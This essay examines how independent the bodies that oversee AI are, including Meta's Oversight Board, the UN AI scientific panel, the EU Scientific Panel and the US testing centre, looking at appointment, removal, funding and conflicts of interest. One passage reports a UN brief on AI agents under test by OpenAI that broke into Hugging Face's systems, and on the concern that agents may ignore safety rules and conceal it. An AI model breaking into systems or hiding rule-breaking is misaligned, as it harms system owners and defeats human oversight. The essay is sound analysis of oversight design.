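In 2019 Meta put $130 million into the trust that funds its Oversight Board, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. Meta chose the first trustees but can't take the money back, so members are protected from a sudden cut after an unwelcome ruling. Meta could still let the money run out, and no one else is likely to replace it. Members who want the board to continue after they leave therefore have a reason to avoid making Meta think it isn't worth funding.

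The board has often ruled against Meta nonetheless. In its early years it overturned the company's decision in most of the cases it reviewed. The board selects disputed cases, so this rate is a poor measure of how often Meta is wrong, but it suggests that members were willing to disagree with the company. In December 2022 they criticised a programme that gave extra review to posts by celebrities and other prominent users, saying that it appeared to serve Meta's business interests.

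Restoring a single post has little effect on Meta's business, and the company created the Oversight Board partly to avoid making such decisions itself. In January 2025 Meta made more important changes without first asking for the board's formal advice, ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxing its rules on hateful speech. The board said in April that Meta had acted hastily. Its members were free to criticise the changes but had no power to stop them. A safety board that could delay a profitable AI model would put this kind of structure under far more pressure than the Oversight Board has faced.

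In 2026, members of the board offered AI companies advice on independent oversight. They know better than anyone how their board works from day to day, but they benefit if others regard it as a success, so their account of its independence needs support from people who are not on it.

The three arrangements differ most in who can end a member's service and where the money comes from.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation board | Meta's Oversight Board |
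|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the first members | Anthropic's directors | Outgoing directors, in talks over Altman's return | Meta, then Meta and the co-chairs |
| Who chooses new members | Sitting trustees, who consult Anthropic | Sitting directors | A committee of members, with trustees' approval |
| Who can end a member's service | Other trustees, at the yearly vote | Other directors | Trustees, for breaking the code of conduct |
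| Financial tie to the company | Trustees own no shares | The foundation owns a large stake | Meta finances the trust |

Sitting members play a large part in choosing new members at all three, so the first group's leanings may last. Meta's board has the clearest protection from removal and the least power over its company's main business. The two may be connected, since a company gives up less by protecting members who can do it little harm.

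### Abolition and resignation

Rules on terms and removal are useful only while the board exists. On March 26, 2019, Google announced an eight-member council of outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had done any work.

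Google's executives ended the council because they had made controversial appointments without preparing their staff, and closing it was the easiest response. They weren't trying to suppress a critical report, since there was none. The case is still a warning to anyone who joins such a body, because the company could close it with a blog post. At Google, as later at OpenAI, employees influenced the outcome more than the council or board members did.

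Members can also resign. Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones carrying Tasers. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company publicly proposed putting such drones in schools. Nine of the 12 members resigned in June, and Axon paused the project.

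It isn't certain that the members changed Axon's mind, because the company announced the pause just before they made their resignations public, and many other people had objected to the idea. Resigning together probably brought them more attention, since one departure might have been dismissed as a personal quarrel much more easily than the loss of three-quarters of the board.

The members of an ethics board can resign en masse only once. Afterwards the company may appoint more agreeable people, and those who left no longer see its plans. The threat of resignation is also weaker if members need the income. Axon's advisers had careers elsewhere, and most could leave without losing their livelihood.

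*How to design an AI ethics board* (Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, 2023) sets out options for five choices a company has to make: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions are binding, and what resources it has. Terms and removal fall under the choice of who sits on the board, but their value depends on the other four choices. A six-year term with removal only for cause would not have protected Google's advisers, because their council had no legal existence apart from the company. The same term would have given more protection on a board like Meta's, which has its own trust and staff.

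### Independence that nobody has measured

No published study appears to have measured how independently members of these boards behave. The evidence consists of charters, press reports and a few public conflicts, so it is much weaker than the evidence on judges or auditors. OpenAI's directors were willing to act against their chief executive, but that was one decision by four people. Anthropic's trustees don't publish their votes and have made only a handful of appointments.

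Meta's board offers the best chance to test whether members become more critical of a company once they can no longer hope for renewal, much as Stiansen did with judges at the European Court of Human Rights. The board has published many decisions, and its members will gradually reach their nine-year limit. Those who joined in May 2020 and stayed would have begun their last permitted term in 2026. However, the board doesn't name the members who dissent. This protects them from Meta, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the prospect of renewal affects their votes. The board could let an outside researcher see the individual votes in confidence and publish only the totals for members who could still be renewed and for those who could not.

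## AI panels and safety agencies appointed by governments

An AI safety panel appointed by a government usually judges other people's products, so a harsh report harms the government less than it would harm a developer. But governments also buy AI, invest in it and want their own country's companies to succeed. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A defence ministry that relies on a model won't want a government panel to find that model unsafe. A government in a dispute with a developer may instead want a report that makes the company's models look more dangerous than they are.

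Members' independence also depends on how many governments appoint them. Members chosen by a single government know whom they have to please. When nearly 200 governments choose together, no member can please them all, and few governments can do much to her alone. But governments may trade support for each other's candidates, which could produce a panel with dozens of members who each owe their seat to one government.

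### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel summarises research on AI's benefits and dangers in a yearly report and can publish shorter briefs when it thinks they are needed. It has no power over developers or governments and isn't supposed to recommend policies.

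According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call in September and October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Secretary-General Guterres says the applications were reviewed by two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, and by the UN's own Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. He then recommended 40 people for the 40 seats.

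Guterres chose 40 people for the 40 seats, about one in 65 applicants, so the Assembly could only accept or refuse his list. Governments had more influence earlier, because he had to give "due consideration" to candidates they nominated. The FAQ doesn't include the number of government nominees among the 40.

Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, recalls that when states negotiated the rules for the UN's AI panel, developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a loose channel for guiding the panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed any opening for government influence. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so he knows the bargaining well but was not a neutral observer.

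The UN General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint an AI panel. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's powers. According to the Inquirer, the United States also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

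Ukraine objected to one expert, nominated by Russia, who it said helped to manage a leading state-owned Russian bank. Ukraine had its own reasons to object because it is at war with Russia, but the concern is reasonable, since a government that controls an expert's main job can influence her without any power over her seat. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against this expert without voting against the other 39. Voting this way makes it hard for a government to block a candidate it considers too outspoken, but it also protects a candidate with a real conflict of interest.

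The United States lost the vote on the UN panel, and the panel went ahead. At the WTO, where reappointment needed consensus, the United States had ended Seung Wha Chang's service by refusing to agree. Majority voting therefore gives UN panel members considerable protection from any single government, even a powerful one.

### What the founding resolution leaves out

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the UN's AI panel. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, so one country's citizens can hold at most 5 percent of the seats. UN employees can't join. Candidates have to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members have to keep these disclosures up to date. The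 resolution doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures or list any interest that would disqualify a candidate.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has no rule on renewal or removal. All 40 terms end on February 11, 2029, and members don't know whether they can be reappointed. If the Assembly allows it, those who want to stay will presumably have to be on a list from Guterres's successor, because he leaves office at the end of 2026. That somewhat weakens the pressure to please the Secretary-General, since members can't yet know what the successor will think of them in 2029. But the pressure could grow as the date approaches, as it did for the American judges Shepherd studied.

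The resolution has no removal rule, so although no government can dismiss a member on its own, a majority of states could try to. Member states removed José Bustani even though his organisation's rules gave him a fixed term. The Assembly could add one sentence limiting members to a single term and another listing the grounds for dismissal. It should also stagger the terms, or the panel may lose all its experienced members on the same day.

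The Assembly will have a chance to do this in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, its agreement on digital technology. At that review, when the members are a little over halfway through their terms, it may also decide whether the panel continues. No member faces an individual vote, but that decision would be close to a vote on all of them, and a member who believes in the panel might tone down a chapter to save it.

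### Donors and unpaid experts

The resolution requires the UN to support the panel from existing resources and invites governments, companies and foundations to add voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reported concern that the panel's secretariat would come to depend on these contributions, including from technology firms. By July 2026 the panel had named four funders, none of them an AI developer: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry.

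If those four gave equal amounts, each would supply 25 percent of the voluntary money, more than the 20 percent limit that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for their supervisory body. The actual shares could be far less even.

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They briefed the General Assembly in June 2026, and the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) provides an automatic transcript. Bengio praised a working meeting the panel had held in Madrid in April, which Spain had offered to host, and asked the states for money to hold more. The request was modest and open, but the co-chair of an independent panel was still asking for funds from the governments that had appointed him and would soon decide the panel's future.

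Members of the UN panel receive no pay, according to AEI's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance*, so an appointer can't threaten a member's income by threatening to remove her. But whoever pays members' salaries may have more influence over them than the UN does. The arrangement also favours experts whose employers can spare them for two or three meetings a week, the usual load while the panel wrote its first report.

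### Members who work for AI companies

By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joelle Barral, a senior research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at a Microsoft lab that applies AI to humanitarian work and health. They know from the inside how companies build AI. But their managers also decide on their promotions, so while they serve they already have the kind of tie to a company that a later job could create.

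At the June briefing, the European Union's delegate asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had links to technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes. Ressa replied that the UN had chosen members for balance between disciplines, sexes and regions, and that they served as individuals. She added that they drafted collectively, so any member could challenge a sentence or record that they couldn't support it, and that they would keep consulting every region.

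Collective drafting is a safeguard, because one biased member has to persuade 39 colleagues. But Ressa didn't mention a rule that would keep a Google employee out of the discussion of a Google model. Balancing members by region and discipline also does little to prevent such conflicts of interest, since AI companies employ people from every region and many disciplines.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (July 2026) that the UN's scientific panel on AI had not shown how it secures its independence. The panel had named its donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and it had published no declarations of members' interests. They also thought it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports, as they do at the UN's climate panel by approving the summary line by line. They stressed that none of this was evidence that anyone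 had captured the panel. One of the critics, Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

They also questioned the panel's evidence. Its report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relies heavily on figures produced by developers or groups close to them. Even a panel with no conflicts of interest could rely on such figures, because developers control most of the data. The panel might at least mark which figures no outsider has checked.

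The UN had already answered part of the criticism. Its FAQ, written before the July report, states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work. This seems to rule out line-by-line approval. Bengio explained the separation when he presented the report in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. He argued that facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences, and cited the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries.

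The FAQ's only rule on conflicts of interest is that members must disclose them. Tucker and colleagues describe three stricter models. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The AI panel could adopt any of these models without asking the General Assembly to change its mandate. A public database would serve it best, because outsiders could compare members' interests with the topics they work on.

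The secretariat poses a harder problem for the panel's independence. Oweke recalls that governments were unwilling to leave the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted to spread the work across UN agencies. The office now coordinates it, with staff from the other two bodies that reviewed the applications. The office therefore organises meetings of members it helped choose, and it also has its own policies to promote. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the office and the panel, and a pooled fund so that no single donation pays for a particular piece of work.

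On September 25, the Byline Times investigation *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The resolution asks members to disclose conflicts but doesn't forbid them, so the acknowledgement isn't an admission that anyone broke the rules.

Some wealthy donors have both invested in AI companies and paid for research on the dangers of AI, so a safety researcher on a panel can be linked to a developer's backers without ever having worked for a developer. If one donor provides most of her laboratory's budget and holds a large stake in a company she is judging, that tie may be stronger than a small consulting contract. A single grant that ended five years ago probably matters little. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart unless the panel publishes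 its members' declarations of interests, which is a strong reason to publish them.

### What forty people can agree on

At the press briefing, Ressa described the preliminary report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because it contained only what all the members could accept. If each of 40 members has a 5 percent chance of rejecting a given sentence, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept it is 13 percent, compared with 60 percent for a panel of ten. A large panel that works by consensus will therefore lose many of its sharper findings even if every member is honest.

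Consensus also gives more influence to members with conflicts of interest. Four technology employees could seldom decide a majority vote among 40 people, but under consensus any one of them might hold up a sentence that her employer would dislike. An expert close to a government could do the same. Ressa told the Assembly that dissent "stays visible", which would solve much of this problem. But Tucker and colleagues found that the text smoothed over disagreement, with only a general note that no member endorses every point.

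The panel has nonetheless criticised a leading developer by name. On September 21, 2026, it released its first brief, on the July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives as its first lesson that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel is more worried that the way developers train agents may give them goals that nobody chose, and that the agents may then deliberately ignore safety rules and cover it up. This concern applies to the whole industry, including the companies that employ some of the panel's members.

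On the day the brief came out, Barral told reporters that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer would probably agree, but the remark is poor evidence that her employer influenced her. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes Ressa and Bengio making similar appeals for a calmer debate at the same event, and neither works for a developer.

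The brief shows that industry members didn't stop the panel from publishing an uncomfortable finding about a company, but it is weaker evidence of independence from governments. OpenAI had already published its own account of the incident, and most of the states that appointed the panel lose nothing when an American company looks careless. The founding resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI, so it can't examine its appointers' military systems, about which they are likely to be most sensitive, or show that it would criticise them.

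### The EU's Scientific Panel

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It also appoints the scientists who advise it on enforcement. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has appointed a 60-member Scientific Panel for two years to advise on these models, the large-scale risks they may pose and how to evaluate them.

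The AI Act is stricter about ties to industry than the UN resolution. Panel members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, which would exclude the Google and Microsoft employees on the UN panel. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must draw up a public declaration of interests. People from industry can instead join a separate Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed at the same time. This resembles the division between advisers and monitors that Adams and Ferreira suggest for company boards.

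The rules do less to limit the members' dependence on the Commission. The Commission selects the experts for their knowledge, with a fair balance of sexes and countries, and decides how many there will be after consulting a board of national officials. The Act lists no grounds for removing a member. The Commission also wrote much of the detail of how the panel works, in an implementing regulation in March 2025.

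The Commission's call for applicants described the two-year term as renewable. If the hope of reappointment influences members mainly in their last two years, it would influence them throughout a term this short. The Commission will also decide on all 60 places at once. If it replaced 15 members for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time, and three others because they were troublesome, an outsider would have great difficulty identifying the three.

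The Commission can also appoint members of the panel to test models on its behalf. This work could interest an academic and give her unusual access, so a member who wants it has a reason to stay on good terms with the Commission long before her term ends.

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a reasoned statement of the facts that it can send to the Commission's AI Office. It can send one if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or if it thinks a model belongs in the Act's class of models with systemic risk, which carries heavier duties. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but it may demand documents, test the model, or require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the product.

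An alert can embarrass the Commission as well as the developer. Suppose the panel warns about a popular model from a European company that the Commission has held up as a success. If the Commission ignores the warning and the model later causes harm, the alert will show that the Commission knew of the risk. A member who hopes for reappointment might foresee this and suggest speaking to officials informally instead, which would leave no formal record.

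The Act doesn't require the panel or the Commission to publish alerts. Some secrecy makes sense, since an alert could describe a weakness that criminals might exploit. But outsiders who can't see the alerts can't judge whether the panel is timid or whether the Commission ignores it. The Commission could answer every alert in writing within 60 days and publish both documents once the danger had passed. That would make the panel harder to ignore and reward members whose warnings turned out to be right.

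### The American testing center

Over three years, the US government's AI testing center has been called the AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (from 2025) and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is a division of the Commerce Department with its own staff, so its members work for the government that appoints them. The department set it up without a specific law to protect it, and its director has no fixed term.

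According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the administration dismissed Collin Burns within days, lost his successor, Chris Fall, within months, and had still not named a permanent director by November. The center's acting director was also the head of its parent institute. The government can easily replace an acting director by announcing a permanent one, without having to explain a dismissal.

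The center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. It may lack the resources, since it has lost staff and gets about an eighth as much money as its British counterpart, or it may have found weaknesses that would be dangerous to describe. But a government could give the same reasons for withholding reports that embarrassed it or a company it favoured. These explanations would be more convincing if the center published at least the titles and dates of its unpublished evaluations.

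The evidence for the claim about the White House is weaker. Two former officials told the Associated Press that someone had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, saying they wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the center. The officials' account is plausible but unproven. They appear to have known about the conversations, but they had left the government and could have had quarrels with it.

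Some critics fear that, if the account is right, officials will soften the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others see an advantage, because the center has little money or influence and President Trump might give it more of both if it worked closer to him. This argument resembles Adams and Ferreira's case for a friendly board. It has some force, since a report that reaches the president can matter more than a better one that nobody in power reads.

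The center's closeness to the White House would be less of a problem if people outside the White House also received its findings. The center could send each report to Congress on the same day as to the president. An informal reporting line is worse than a formal one in this respect, because it leaves no record of what the staff first wrote and what an official asked them to change.

The pressure on the center could sometimes favour harshness. Tucker and colleagues describe a June 2026 Commerce Department order that made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days, until the government reversed it at its own discretion. The administration had already dropped Burns, reportedly over his past work for Anthropic. Staff at a testing center in the same department could conclude that whether a harsh report is welcome depends on the company.

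It has also become less clear who directs the center. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which also includes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Associated Press doesn't say that the center's staff report to the force. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the AP that the appointments frame AI model safety as a national security matter, which calls for secrecy and leaves decisions to the executive. If the center ends up working mainly for the force, it will have less reason to resume publishing.

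Developers also have some power over the center. Under President Biden they agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with it, so a company that dislikes its findings might share less. OpenAI has publicly asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The company may not see the center as a threat, may prefer one federal tester to many state laws, or may sincerely want better testing.

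### Comparing the three bodies

The UN panel's members depend least on any one appointer, and CAISSI's director depends most.

| Tie | UN panel | EU Scientific Panel | CAISSI's director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Secretary-General's list of 40, approved by the General Assembly | European Commission | US executive branch |
| Renewal | Three-year term, no rule on renewal | Two-year term, renewable | No fixed term |
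| Removal | No rule | No grounds listed in the AI Act | Possible within days of hiring |
| Later jobs | No limits, and some members already work for technology companies | Independence from AI providers required while serving | General federal limits on contacting former colleagues |
| Pay | None, though donors support the panel's work | Possible extra work testing models | Government salary |

A critical report is good evidence of a panel's independence only if a dependent panel would have been unlikely to publish it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks a panel has a 50 percent chance of being independent. An independent panel might criticise a careless developer 80 percent of the time, and a panel afraid of its appointers 70 percent of the time, because the appointers wouldn't much mind. Such a criticism should raise the outsider's confidence only to 53 percent. But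 if an independent panel would criticise the government that appointed it 40 percent of the time, and a fearful panel only 5 percent of the time, one such criticism should raise the outsider's confidence to 89 percent.

The UN panel's brief on OpenAI provides mostly weak evidence of the panel's independence. One of CAISSI's best-known evaluations, which the agency published under its previous name in September 2025, is also weak evidence of independence. It found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The finding may well be correct, but it was also what the administration wanted to hear. A published report on a dangerous flaw in a model that the Pentagon had just bought would be much stronger evidence of the agency's independence.

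If a body never criticises its appointer, that is weaker evidence against its independence, because even an independent panel often has no occasion to criticise a government. On the same numbers, it should lower the outsider's confidence from 50 to 39 percent. Outsiders can't make even this rough calculation for CAISSI, which publishes nothing, or for the EU panel, which can keep its alerts private.

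The UN panel will provide a better test in 2027, when it expects to publish its first full annual report and the General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues. If that report is noticeably milder toward governments than both the preliminary report and those published after the review, the timing would suggest that the prospect of renewal influenced the panel, much as it suggested that the prospect of reappointment influenced judges. However, three or four reports are a tiny sample, and AI will have changed between them.
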